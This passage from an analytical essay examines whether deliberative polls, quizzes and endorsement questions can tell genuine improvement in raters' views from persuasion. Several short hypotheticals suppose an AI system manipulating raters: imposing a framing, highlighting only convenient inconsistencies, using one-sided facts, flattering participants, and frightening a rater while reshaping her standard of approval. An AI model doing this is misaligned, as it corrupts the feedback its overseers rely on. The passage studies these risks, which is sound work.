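This association was stronger in rooms where speakers justified their views more. Where justification scored one point higher on a scale from 1 to 5, the 1.6 points became about 2.1. New arguments made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues read this as a sign that people take up well-reasoned arguments. But justification was scored partly on whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a vivid story about one unusual patient would score well. Good reasoning could therefore explain why rooms with higher scores moved further towards the speakers' views, but so could skilful storytelling. This poll also had no control group, and the briefing may have changed people's minds before they spoke, although that explains less about those who stayed silent.

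### Agreeing on the question

People can also come to see a question more similarly without agreeing on the answer. Voting theory gives one reason this matters. Suppose three raters rank three options for the dying father: full treatment, a two-week trial of treatment, and comfort care.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full treatment | Trial | Comfort care |
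| 2 | Trial | Comfort care | Full treatment |
| 3 | Comfort care | Full treatment | Trial |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer full treatment to the trial, raters 1 and 2 prefer the trial to comfort care, and raters 2 and 3 prefer comfort care to full treatment. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option a developer picked, two of the three raters would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

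From most treatment to least, the options are full treatment, the trial and comfort care. A ranking is *single-peaked* on this order if the person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options, this means not putting the middle one last. The rankings of raters 1 and 2 are single-peaked, but rater 3's is not, because she puts the trial last. After a discussion, she might come to see the question as one about how much treatment to give, and rank comfort care first, the trial second and full treatment third. The trial would then beat each of the other options by two votes to one. The cycle would be gone, although the raters would still have three different favourites. They would have reached *meta-agreement*, which is agreement on what a question is about, such as a common ordering of the options, without agreement on the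 answer.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberative polls have this effect. They measured how close a group is to being single-peaked as

S = m/n,

where *n* is the number of people and *m* is the largest number whose rankings all fit one left-to-right order. For the three raters, S rises from 2/3 to 1. If nobody ranks two options equally, S cannot fall below 2/3 with three options or 1/3 with four.

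Across nine polls and 13 issues, S rose by an average of 0.10. The average rise was 0.13 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, such as how Texas utilities should generate electricity. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on a proposal to share property taxes among towns around New Haven, Connecticut. On the three prominent issues, including whether Australia should become a republic, S did not rise on average.

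Participants agreed more about how the options related to one another, but slightly less about which was best. The researchers measured agreement on the best option by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the results. This index rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.046 on average.

On some of the Texas issues, S started at about 0.4, not far above what random rankings of four options would give. Some of the rise may come from people who had no real ranking before the event and formed one during it. Forming a ranking would still be worth something, but it differs from correcting a view already held. List and colleagues acknowledge that people can become single-peaked by copying the rankings of politicians they trust. They doubt that copying explains the whole rise, because the rise was larger among participants who knew more by the end of the weekend. An AI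 system could supply a common ordering just as easily. If it tells every rater that the question is how much suffering to accept, their rankings may align because they have all adopted its framing.

Supporters of meta-agreement say it is easier to reach than agreement on the answer, and more accommodating of differences of opinion. In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue that neither claim holds once all the necessary assumptions are stated. In List and colleagues' account, people have to settle on the same issue, put the options in the same order, and then rank them only by distance along that order.

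Rater 3, for example, may have put the trial last because she thinks that two weeks of intensive care would bring most of the pain and little of the hope. That is a sensible view, but it isn't about the amount of treatment. If the discussion persuades her to drop it because everyone else is talking about the amount of treatment, the group avoids a cycle by losing a good reason. A rise in S doesn't show whether this has happened.

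Computer simulations raise another doubt. Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, modelled people who revise their rankings in response to one another's. Deliberation usually brought the simulated groups closer to a pattern that is looser than single-peakedness, because it lets a person have several equally good favourites, but that still prevents cycles. When participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions, however, deliberation tended to create cycles. Both results held whether or not participants reached meta-agreement. The simulations cannot show how often real groups behave like this, but they do show that whether a group's preferences make sense depends on more than meta-agreement.

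### Whether separate groups reach the same place

For a stronger test, a developer could restore the independence that the original argument needs by assigning raters to small groups at random and keeping the groups apart. Half of the groups would read a briefing by someone who favours treatment, and half would read one by someone who favours comfort care. Both briefings would have to cover the main arguments on each side. The developer would also randomise which side's case comes first and who speaks first. If raters are responding to the reasons, these details should make little difference to the groups' final preferences.

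Suppose there are 40 groups of five, and final answers within a group have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If a rater's group made no difference, the group averages would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5/√5, or about 1.1. If they actually vary by 1.8, the excess variance is 1.8² − 1.1², or about 2. The group a rater happened to join then accounts for roughly a quarter of the total variance in final answers. Something within the groups, such as a dominant speaker or an early majority, has moved them toward different answers. The developer can make the same comparison between the two briefings and between the two orders.

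Independence also makes agreement more informative. Suppose that each group has an 80 per cent chance of choosing comfort care if the better reasons favour it, and a 50 per cent chance if the reasons are evenly balanced. Five independent groups would then be about ten times as likely to all choose comfort care if the better reasons favoured it as if the reasons were evenly balanced. But if all five read the same briefing, and that briefing would lead almost anyone to choose comfort care, they will all choose it either way, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than one group's choice. A panel of judges who all watch the same debate between two AI systems has a similar problem.

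Researchers have already tried parts of this design. At American town meetings on fiscal policy, organisers assigned people to tables at random, so researchers could measure how the mix of people at a table affected each person's views. They did not find the usual group polarization. In the New Haven poll, half of the 132 participants discussed the local airport first and tax sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, nearly all of the rise in S on tax sharing came around the time participants discussed it. This is good evidence that the discussions caused the rise, rather than the advance reading or the practice of answering twice. It does not show whether separate groups would favour the same policy. In simulations that build on the model by Rad and Roy, how early an opinion was voiced influenced the outcome more, on average, than how popular it was, which suggests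 that the order of speaking deserves particular attention.

Even the full design would not remove some shared errors. Both briefing authors may rely on the same outdated survival figure, and a prejudice that nearly everyone holds will be present in every group. If an AI system leads all the discussions, every group will be exposed to its habits of argument. Using several systems helps only if their faults differ.

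### When disagreement should last

People who reason well from the same evidence should usually move closer together on questions of fact, but that expectation is much weaker for questions of value. Two raters may both favour treatment at first because they believe that the father has a 30 per cent chance of recovery. They then learn that the chance is 2 per cent. One switches to comfort care, while the other still favours treatment because they believe that doctors should preserve life for as long as they can. Both now understand the choice better, but they disagree because they care about different things, which did not show while they both believed the false figure.

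Some of the divergence in deliberative polls may come from discoveries of this kind. It may equally come from one-sided discussion groups, and a developer can't tell which from the spread of final answers. The developer can learn more by asking each rater to estimate the chance of recovery as well as make a choice. If the estimates converge on the correct figure while the choices stay split, the procedure has probably corrected a factual mistake and left a difference of values. If the choices converge while the estimates stay scattered, the developer should look for an influence other than the evidence.

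## Whether opinion change follows learning

If a briefing improves people's judgment by informing them, the people who learn most from it should account for most of the change in opinion. If people who learned nothing changed their opinions just as much, the cause was probably something else, such as a likeable speaker or a wish to please the organisers.

Average changes in knowledge and opinion cannot show whether opinion change follows learning. *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, a guide from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, says that people at deliberative events learn new information and change their opinions in line with it. The guide cites changes across 58 measures of opinion in nine national deliberative polls. But both averages can change even if the participants who learn are not the ones who change their opinions, so researchers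 have to compare learning and opinion change person by person.

### How the test works

Participants take a factual quiz before and after the reflection procedure. For the end-of-life question, it might cover the father's chance of recovery, what intensive care involves and what comfort care includes. A person's *knowledge gain* is the share of questions she gets right afterwards minus the share she got right before. Researchers then fit a regression:

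O<sub>1</sub> − O<sub>0</sub> = a + b × (K<sub>1</sub> − K<sub>0</sub>) + e.

O<sub>0</sub> and O<sub>1</sub> are her opinions before and after, and K<sub>0</sub> and K<sub>1</sub> are her quiz scores from 0 to 1. The constant *a* is the expected shift of someone who learned nothing, and *b* is the extra shift of someone who went from no right answers to all of them. The
term *e* is the part of the shift that the regression doesn't explain.

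Suppose the 200 raters score their support for comfort care from 0 to 100. Half of them learn all the facts in the quiz and half learn none. Those who learn the facts move 12 points toward comfort care and the others move 2, so the average shift is 7 points, *a* is 2 and *b* is 10. If learning caused the difference between the groups, it accounts for 5 of the 7 points, because it added 10 points for half of the raters. Now suppose that both groups move 7 points. The average shift is the same, but *b* is 0, and there is no sign that learning the facts caused any of it.

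How much each rater learns isn't randomly assigned, so raters who learn more may change their opinions more for reasons other than the facts. They may also be more attentive, more open to changing their minds, or keener to do what the developer seems to want.

### The first deliberative poll

In April 1994, 301 people from across Britain met in Manchester for the first deliberative poll, a weekend of discussion about crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) report in *Considered Opinions* that average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. Participants became less keen on prison and more protective of suspects' rights, but their support for the death penalty did not change.

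The quiz had eight true-or-false questions, four about the legal system and four about British politics. The researchers dropped one that turned out to be a trick question. On the other seven, the average score rose from 52 to 62 per cent. Most of the gain came from two questions. The share of people who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and the share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Scores on the politics questions hardly changed.

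Luskin and his co-authors used each person's final knowledge score in their regression as a stand-in for learning. They did not use knowledge gain because someone who starts with all seven answers right cannot gain any, even though people who already know a lot about a subject usually learn more about it. The regression also allowed for how far each person had started from the rest of her discussion group. The results below put opinions on a scale from 0 to 100.

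| Opinion | Average shift | Extra shift with all seven answers right, compared with none | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish more strictly | −5.9 | −7.5 | 2.9 |
| Give the police more power | −6.2 | −10.0 | 3.6 |
| Relax protections for suspects | −3.9 | −7.7 | 3.2 |
| Rely more on self-protection | −3.4 | −6.6 | 3.6 |
| Tackle social causes, such as poor discipline in schools | +4.8 | −0.7 | 2.5 |

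On four of the five opinions, people who knew more at the end had moved further in the same direction as the whole group. The evidence is weakest for self-protection, where the result was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, a more lenient test that looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

The share of the shift this explains depends on how much people learned. The regression predicts that someone with no right answers at the end would have moved 1.3 points against strict punishment, compared with an average of 5.9. Attributing the other 4.6 points to learning would assume that participants arrived knowing none of the answers, but they already knew 52 per cent of them. Their measured gain was just under 10 percentage points. Multiplying that by 7.5 gives 0.7 points, or about an eighth of the shift. This is probably too low, since seven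 questions can cover only a small part of what people learn in a weekend, but the true figure could be anywhere between 0.7 and 4.6 points.

A bigger problem is that Luskin and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the final score with the starting score, as they report in a footnote. The starting score can't reflect anything learned at the event, so the regression cannot distinguish people who learned a lot from people who already knew a lot. The researchers say they prefer the final score partly for rhetorical reasons, because it is less satisfying to show that people who start with more information change more. Neither education nor class predicted who changed, which is some evidence that knowledge isn't just a proxy for social advantage. But the people who knew more may have followed the arguments more closely or taken the weekend more seriously.

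### The EU-wide poll

Later work on deliberative polls also attributes part of the change in opinion to learning. Sanders lists Fishkin and Luskin (2005) among the studies that reached this conclusion. List and colleagues found that people who knew more by the end more often ranked options along a common order. This also suggests that learning contributes, though the finding too relies on final knowledge.

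Sanders found no link between learning and opinion change in the EU-wide poll of 2009. He measured each participant's knowledge gain with a quiz on immigration, climate change and the European Union, scored from 0 to 6. Participants took it in April, before the event, and again in August, about two months after it. Their scores rose significantly, while the control group's barely changed. He then estimated how far this gain predicted changes in eight opinions among the 348 participants.

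On a scale from 0 to 10, each extra right answer went with a change of −0.07 in tolerance toward immigrants and +0.03 in support for climate policy, and either figure could easily be due to chance. None of the eight estimates was significant at the 5 per cent level. The largest, 0.10 for people's overall view of the European Union, narrowly missed. Sanders also used the final score instead of the gain, as in the Manchester study, and got almost the same results. Learning did not matter reliably more in combination with other factors, such as better group discussions. Only 4 of the 56 combinations he tested were significant, and chance alone would produce about three.

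A short quiz could hide a real link. The difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either, and in a simple regression this noise shrinks *b* toward zero. Suppose that a share *r* of the variance in quiz scores reflects real differences in knowledge, and that people's first and second scores have a correlation of *c*. If both quizzes are equally reliable, the share of the variance in gains that reflects real differences in learning is

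(r − c) / (1 − c).

With r = 0.7 and c = 0.6, this is 0.25, so a true slope of 10 would come out as about 2.5.

Even with that noise, learning probably does not explain the shift on immigration. Participants became about 0.4 points more tolerant relative to the control group. If they gained one right answer on average, each additional right answer would have to add 0.4 points to explain the whole shift, and noise would shrink the measured effect to a quarter of that, or 0.1 points. The estimate is −0.07, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, so anything above about 0.03 is unlikely.

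Learning could still have pushed people in opposite directions. The political scientist John Zaller found that knowledge can reinforce the views people already hold, and Sanders thinks his own results fit this pattern. A rater who cares most about preserving life might learn that treatment could give the father another month and favor continuing it more strongly. Another, who cares most about comfort, might learn how painful that month would be and favor stopping more strongly. Both changed because of what they learned, but their shifts cancel out, so *b* is zero. This kind of reinforcement would not explain why average opinion moved, though.

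Participants may also have formed their opinions from facts they later forgot. The Manchester organisers gave their second quiz on the last day, when people could still remember what they had heard. By August, someone in the EU-wide poll might still have held her new view of immigration but forgotten the figures behind it.

Sanders suggests that the event may have had a liberal atmosphere, because the academics who organise deliberative polls tend to be liberal and may convey this without meaning to. Such an atmosphere would affect people whether or not they learned anything, and it might explain why participants also became fonder of the European Union. He has no direct evidence for this, but he proposes testing it by holding events that are identical except in how the organisers present them.

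### Predicting informed opinion from a survey

Some political scientists try to estimate what an informed public would think without informing anyone. Larry Bartels used this method to study votes in 1996, and Scott Althaus used a similar one to study opinions on policy in 1998. They began with an ordinary survey that included a knowledge quiz and estimated how opinion varied with knowledge among people with similar backgrounds. For a choice between replies A and B, the equation would be

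Pr(B<sub>i</sub>) = F(a + bK<sub>i</sub> + cD<sub>i</sub> + dK<sub>i</sub>D<sub>i</sub>).

K<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s quiz score from 0 to 1, and D<sub>i</sub> stands for her age, education and other characteristics. F is a curve that turns the sum into a probability. The last term lets knowledge matter differently for different kinds of people. The researchers then give everyone a perfect score, leave their other characteristics as they are, and average the predictions:

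P* = (1/N) × Σ F(a + b + cD<sub>i</sub> + dD<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose half of the raters are under 50 and half are older, and half of each age group is well informed. Among younger raters, 40 per cent of the uninformed and 60 per cent of the informed prefer B. Among older raters, the figures are 50 and 80 per cent. Actual support for B is then 57.5 per cent. If everyone answered like the informed raters in their age group, it would be 70 per cent.

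Bartels wanted to test the idea that voters who know little can use simple cues to vote as if they were well informed. For example, when President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without taking off the husk, Mexican American voters might have concluded that he knew little about their lives and would not look after their interests. In a later essay, *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels says that he has no idea whether that conclusion was right, and that neither does the scholar who used the example. Bartels instead compared actual votes in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with the votes his equation predicted for fully informed people. He concluded that cues did not make up for missing knowledge and that individual errors did not cancel out across the electorate.

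The method assumes, implausibly, that among people with the same background, the better informed differ from the rest only in what they know. Two women of the same age and education may have different quiz scores because one of them volunteers at a hospice, and she may have volunteered because she already favoured comfort care. An equation that attributes her preference to her knowledge would predict that everyone else would share it if they knew as much, even if their values differed from hers.

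Deliberative polls avoid part of this problem because they compare the same people's opinions before and after informing them. The Manchester results also cast some doubt on the survey method, which predicts what an informed public would think from the opinions of people who already know more. In Manchester, people who arrived knowing more changed their opinions more over the weekend. If the weekend brought them closer to an informed view, the opinions they arrived with were a poor basis for that prediction.

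A further limit, which Martin Gilens reported in 2001, is that general political knowledge does not adequately capture the effect of specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or falling. In part of his research he gave such facts to randomly chosen survey respondents and not to others, so he did not have to assume that informed and uninformed people are otherwise alike. A developer could do the same by putting the father's survival figure in a random half of the briefings. If raters who read it moved 9 points toward comfort care and the others moved 4, the figure would have caused about 5 of the 9 points.

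### How the link can mislead

Whoever writes the quiz decides what counts as learning. In Manchester, the two questions with the largest gains were both about how many people Britain imprisons, and both answers could make a reader think that Britain imprisons too many. The quiz had no question on, for example, how many crimes released prisoners commit. Someone who learned many facts supporting longer prison sentences could have scored no higher than someone who learned nothing.

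The same facts can therefore raise knowledge scores and shift opinions without giving people a fair picture. Suppose the end-of-life briefing accurately describes the pain of intensive care and the low chance of recovery, but omits that many patients in this condition want more time with their families. Raters who study it closely will do better on the quiz and move further toward B. Learning and opinion change will be strongly linked, even though a one-sided selection of facts produced both. An AI system could easily produce this result, since models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence.

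A partial remedy is to include facts that favour each side and analyse the two sets separately. Raters who learn that many patients want more time should move toward treatment, or at least move less toward comfort care. If every fact seems to push raters toward comfort care, including facts that count against it, they are probably responding to something other than what the facts imply. They may be attentive people who also go along with whoever is speaking.

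Guessing can also be mistaken for learning. The Manchester researchers scored "don't know" as wrong, so a person who guessed on all seven true-or-false questions would average 3.5 right answers, while an equally ignorant person who answered "don't know" every time would get none. Scores could therefore rise if a friendly weekend made people more willing to guess. The researchers tried deducting a point for each wrong answer and found that it made very little difference, which suggests that guessing was not a serious problem in their study.

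Learning can also follow a change of opinion. A rater might switch to B because a nurse in her group told a moving story, and then pay more attention to facts that support B. Quizzes at the start and end would not show which came first. It would help to test raters' knowledge and ask their opinions after the briefing, and again after the discussion. If most of the learning came from the briefing but opinions moved only after the discussion, the facts alone were probably not enough to change anyone's mind.

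People can also change their minds for good reasons without learning a new fact. In Manchester, experts who defended suspects' rights asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused. Luskin and colleagues note that many may not often have done this, and think the increased support for suspects' rights may have come partly from seeing the issue differently, not just from new information. A factual quiz would not measure that change in perspective. Such a change might also explain why knowledge did not predict the shift toward tackling social causes, since group discussions often turned to the importance of values and the family's role in teaching them. But a persuasive speaker who praised family values could have produced the same pattern.

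### Reading a strong link and a missing link

A strong link between learning and opinion change is evidence that the change didn't come from influences that affect everyone about equally, such as pleasant surroundings or a general wish to please. It is much weaker evidence against the influence of a slanted briefing, because the people who absorb the slant best will also learn the most. The link is good evidence of improvement only if the quiz covers facts on both sides. Ideally, the developer would also randomly assign which facts each person receives.

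If opinion change doesn't follow learning, how much that matters depends on what the raters disagreed about. If the 200 raters disagreed mainly because some believed a false survival figure, and those who learned the true one changed their opinions no more than the rest, the developer should doubt that the briefing improved their judgment. This conclusion is weak with a short quiz, but a longer quiz and a few thousand raters would make it much firmer. If the raters disagreed mainly about whether an extra month is worth the pain, they may have had little to learn, and the developer would remain about as uncertain as before. Asking them why they changed their opinions would then be more useful than a longer quiz.

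## Whether people endorse the change and how it came about

A quiz can't show why a rater changed her mind about the worth of an extra month of life, so a developer might ask her whether the change was a good one. Her reply will depend on what the developer asks. She might stand by her new answer, call her old answer a mistake, or approve of how the discussion changed her mind. *Process endorsement* is a person's approval of how her view changed, rather than of the new view itself.

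A person can stand by a new preference, think the old one was a mistake, or find the discussion fair, and can make any one of these judgments without the others. One rater stands by reply B and says A was a mistake, because she had believed a false survival figure. Another stands by B but doesn't think she was wrong before, since the discussion made her care more about comfort. A third stands by B but still resents the AI system for frightening her with a rare case. A fourth found the discussion fair and went back to A. A developer who asked only whether people were happy with their answers would put all four in the same group.

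### Choosing rules and then breaking them

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not keep the choice once she understood that. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw 18 rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Diagrams of coloured circles explained each rule, and participants decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard principles of decision theory, including transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires someone who picks X from X, Y and Z to pick X again when only X and Y are on offer. Six more were the exact opposites of these principles. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, requires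 someone who picks X over Y and Y over Z to pick Z over X. The rest were meaningless rules that made the opposites harder to spot. Any decision could determine a participant's pay, so letting a bad rule choose could cost her money.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers took from earlier studies where people often broke the standard rules. Finally, each participant saw every rule she had chosen next to any of her lottery choices that broke it, with a neutral explanation of which choices would have followed the rule. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

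The opposite rules guard against experimenter demand. People chose the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent. If they had accepted rules to please the researchers, to save effort or because they were confused, they should have accepted the opposites about as readily as the standard rules. But choosing a rule did not help people follow it. They broke rules they had chosen 30 per cent of the time and rules they had not chosen 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

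| What the participant did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choice to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the conflicts with standard rules came from mistaken lottery choices. The right-hand column gives a rough idea of how much of that half obedience could explain, since people changed their choices to fit an absurd rule in a fifth of conflicts with one. People who picked an absurd rule may have been unusually obedient or confused, but the pattern was similar among those who had picked both a standard rule and its opposite. They changed their lottery choices in 40 per cent of conflicts with the standard rule and 19 per cent of conflicts with the opposite.

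Leaving a conflict in place is hard to interpret, because the person might accept the rule but want an exception, or might just be tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants chose more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33 per cent of conflicts in place at the first opportunity for a given rule, and 65 per cent at the last.

The researchers also ran a shorter online study with 500 people on a single principle, the independence rule. It requires someone who picks X over Y to keep that preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Three-quarters of participants chose the rule and a quarter chose its opposite. But when people's lottery choices conflicted with the rule or its opposite, they changed those choices to fit 31 per cent of the time in both cases.

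The online study also gives some reason to doubt that people change their choices because they have thought harder. Participants took a test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. People who changed their choices also made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for people who dropped the rule, though Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a quick response can signal a strong preference. Some people may also have used the rule to settle choices they had found difficult. One participant reported switching exactly the choices that had been most troubling, and for someone like that the rule may have broken a tie without correcting any error.

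### Two rules out of six

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. The original totals give more weight to people who broke many rules and to rules with many test questions. For each person and each rule she had chosen and broken, Bayle and colleagues instead calculated a *reconciliation rate*:

R = (V<sub>before</sub> − V<sub>after</sub>) / V<sub>before</sub>.

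V<sub>before</sub> is the share of the relevant tests in which she broke the rule, and V<sub>after</sub> is the share in which she still broke it after having the chance to change her lottery choices. Someone who broke a rule in two tests out of four and corrected one of the two violations has a rate of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5, or 50 per cent. The table gives the original figures for each rule, with the result of the reanalysis in the last column.

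| Rule | What it requires | Changed choice to fit the rule | Changed choice to fit its opposite | Clear difference in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Don't switch from X to Y because Z is no longer on offer | 78% of 63 conflicts | 14% of 42 | Yes |
| Transitivity | If you pick X over Y and Y over Z, pick X over Z | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 | Yes |
| Consistency | Make the same choice every time | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 | No |
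| Branch independence | Don't switch when a part that both lotteries share is replaced by another shared part | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 | No |
| Independence | Don't switch when the same third lottery is mixed into both | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 | No |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 | No |

The pattern therefore held clearly for only two of the six rules, though it may also hold for the other four. The gap for consistency is large, but it is based on only seven conflicts because so few people chose the opposite of that rule. The evidence against the pattern is stronger for independence, because the online study also found no difference there.

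Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The average reconciliation rate was 21 per cent for the rule and 7 per cent for its opposite, compared with 71 and 17 per cent in the original laboratory data, so the effect persisted but was much smaller. In the new sample 78 per cent of people chose the rule, but 51 per cent chose its opposite, which makes the 78 per cent weaker evidence of approval than it would be alone.

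The researchers offer two explanations for why people rarely corrected their violations of some rules. People may reject the rule, which is how Bayle and colleagues interpret violations of independence. Or they may not see the conflict even when someone points it out, because independence, branch independence and dominance all involve complicated mixtures of lotteries. The difference matters because a developer should respect the preference of someone who rejects a rule, but a person who never understood it has not endorsed anything.

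The opposite rules may also create a bias, because Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspect that a sensible rule looks better beside an absurd one. They left out the opposites in an experiment with 237 people in Bonn. They also showed people what each lottery would have paid when the other one won, and let everyone review all their choices about a rule together, whether or not there was a conflict. Average approval of the four rules they tested was 61 per cent, ranging from 40 per cent for branch independence to 83 per cent for dominance.

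One of their examples shows why someone might knowingly break even the dominance rule. Lottery 1 offers a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9. Lottery 2 offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9, so lottery 1 is better. However, a single random number from 1 to 100 decides what both lotteries pay, and for 20 of those numbers lottery 2 pays €30 while lottery 1 pays nothing. A person who would bitterly regret missing that €30 might prefer lottery 2.

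Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up approving of the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up not approving. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. The missing opposites almost certainly don't explain all of this, since the researchers changed several other features at the same time. Their measure also has a weakness, because a bored participant who never chose a rule and never revised anything would count as an intentional violator. Still, approval of a rule evidently depends on how researchers present it.

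### Inconsistent plans for retirement

People can also reconsider their choices without seeing a general rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments. An investor chose a safe or risky option at age 35 and, if she chose the risky one, faced a similar choice at 50. The survey presented the same decisions in seven forms. One form, for example, showed a chain of 50-50 gambles, and another showed only the overall chance of each final income. Participants later saw pairs of their inconsistent answers on one screen and were asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Those who thought the answers should match could decide which one to change, and anyone could keep both or swap both.

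Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the exercise. At the start, their answers contained 22.4 per cent of the possible inconsistencies across the different forms. By the end of the second session this had fallen to 8.4 per cent, although some inconsistencies had returned between the sessions.

One exception was an inconsistency that was about as common at the end (14.2 per cent) as at the beginning (13.9 per cent). Some participants chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, although it was no longer available and so, according to standard theory, should not have mattered. The researchers thought that people might be comparing their prospects with the payoff they had given up, much as people do when they feel regret. Their model of this comparison predicted that people would take more risks after turning down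 the safe option, but about as many choices became more cautious as became less cautious. Participants may have had good reasons for the inconsistency, but the study does not identify them.

When participants revised an answer, the survey asked them why. About 46 per cent of the time they said their first choice had been a mistake, and 38 per cent of the time they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both replies as support for consistency, but the difference between them matters for telling improvement from persuasion. A participant who revises her answer because she misread a diagram has corrected an error, but if the survey changed what she wanted, that change still needs its own justification.

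Benjamin and colleagues regard experimenter demand as the central limitation of any method that confronts people with their inconsistencies. As a check, they also showed participants pairs of answers that were already consistent, which made up about half of all the pairs shown. Participants revised only 1.9 per cent of these, compared with 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs, so merely inviting people to reconsider does not make them change. But the check can't detect a desire to look consistent, because a person with that motive would also leave consistent answers alone and revise the others. Very few participants said they had chosen what they thought the researchers wanted, but Benjamin and colleagues treat this as weak evidence.

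Comparing the two sessions is more helpful. If people had only been making their answers consistent with one another, they might well have changed them in a different direction each time. The share of choices that matched across the two sessions rose from 68 per cent before any revision to 72 per cent afterwards. That suggests some movement toward settled preferences, though the gain is modest compared with the fall of nearly two-thirds in inconsistencies.

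Someone who decides which inconsistencies people see can steer their views. One example is the rater who wants treatment for her own father but comfort care for a stranger. An AI system that favours comfort care could point this out and dwell on the stranger's suffering until she changes her answer about her father. It could also not mention any inconsistency that would push her the other way. She would end up more consistent and would probably say she had corrected a mistake.

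### Asking other people about the change

A developer could instead ask other people whether a change was for the better. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a method for this, the *moral graph*, in 2024. As *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a language model first interviews each participant about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The aim is to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what the participant would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Under this method, these considerations are the participant's values if they matter to the participant as more than a means to something else.

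Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. Each judgment becomes an arrow between two values, and the arrows form the graph. In the end-of-life case, one value might be "look for every chance of more time" and another "find out what he would have wanted to do with the time". If most participants think moving from the first to the second would make someone wiser, and few think the same of moving back, a developer has a reason to prefer the second even if most people currently hold the first. Counting the raters' answers would show only which value was more popular.

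The method draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, whose work suggests what such a gain might be. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one, or settle a conflict between two others. For example, respect for the listener can explain why honesty should sometimes take priority over tact and sometimes not.

Participants judge the step from one value to the next, which a simple before-and-after survey ignores. But they judge a description of the step, which leaves out how any particular person came to take it. A participant might take an admirable step because an AI system flattered her, and others would still call it a gain in wisdom. Broad values may also sound wiser than specific ones without giving better guidance. "Respect the whole person" is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor should continue treatment.

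The interviews also carry a risk, because the language model may suggest a value that the participant then adopts as her own. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem for methods that record values as plain text. After a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what people would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. The researchers add that the system may have understood a satisfied user or subtly manipulated her, with no clear way to tell which.

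Edelman and colleagues, who include all three creators of the moral graph, now treat it as one example of a broader approach, *thick models of value*. These models would record the reasons behind a value and how it relates to other values. One purpose is to distinguish changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. The researchers acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. It also relies on endorsement to tell the two kinds of change apart, and manipulation can affect endorsement too.

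### When manipulation produces its own approval

Suppose an AI system gradually persuades a rater that fear is a wise guide in medical decisions, and then frightens her into choosing comfort care. The developer asks her whether it was acceptable to frighten her. She says yes, because she now believes fear is a wise guide. The system has changed both her choice and the standard she uses to judge how she reached it.

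A person may also approve of a change in her preferences because she doesn't know how it happened, like the people in Lund who defended political answers they had never given. People sometimes give higher ratings to an AI system that has misled them. Even a rater who suspects she was misled may prefer to believe that she changed her mind for good reasons.

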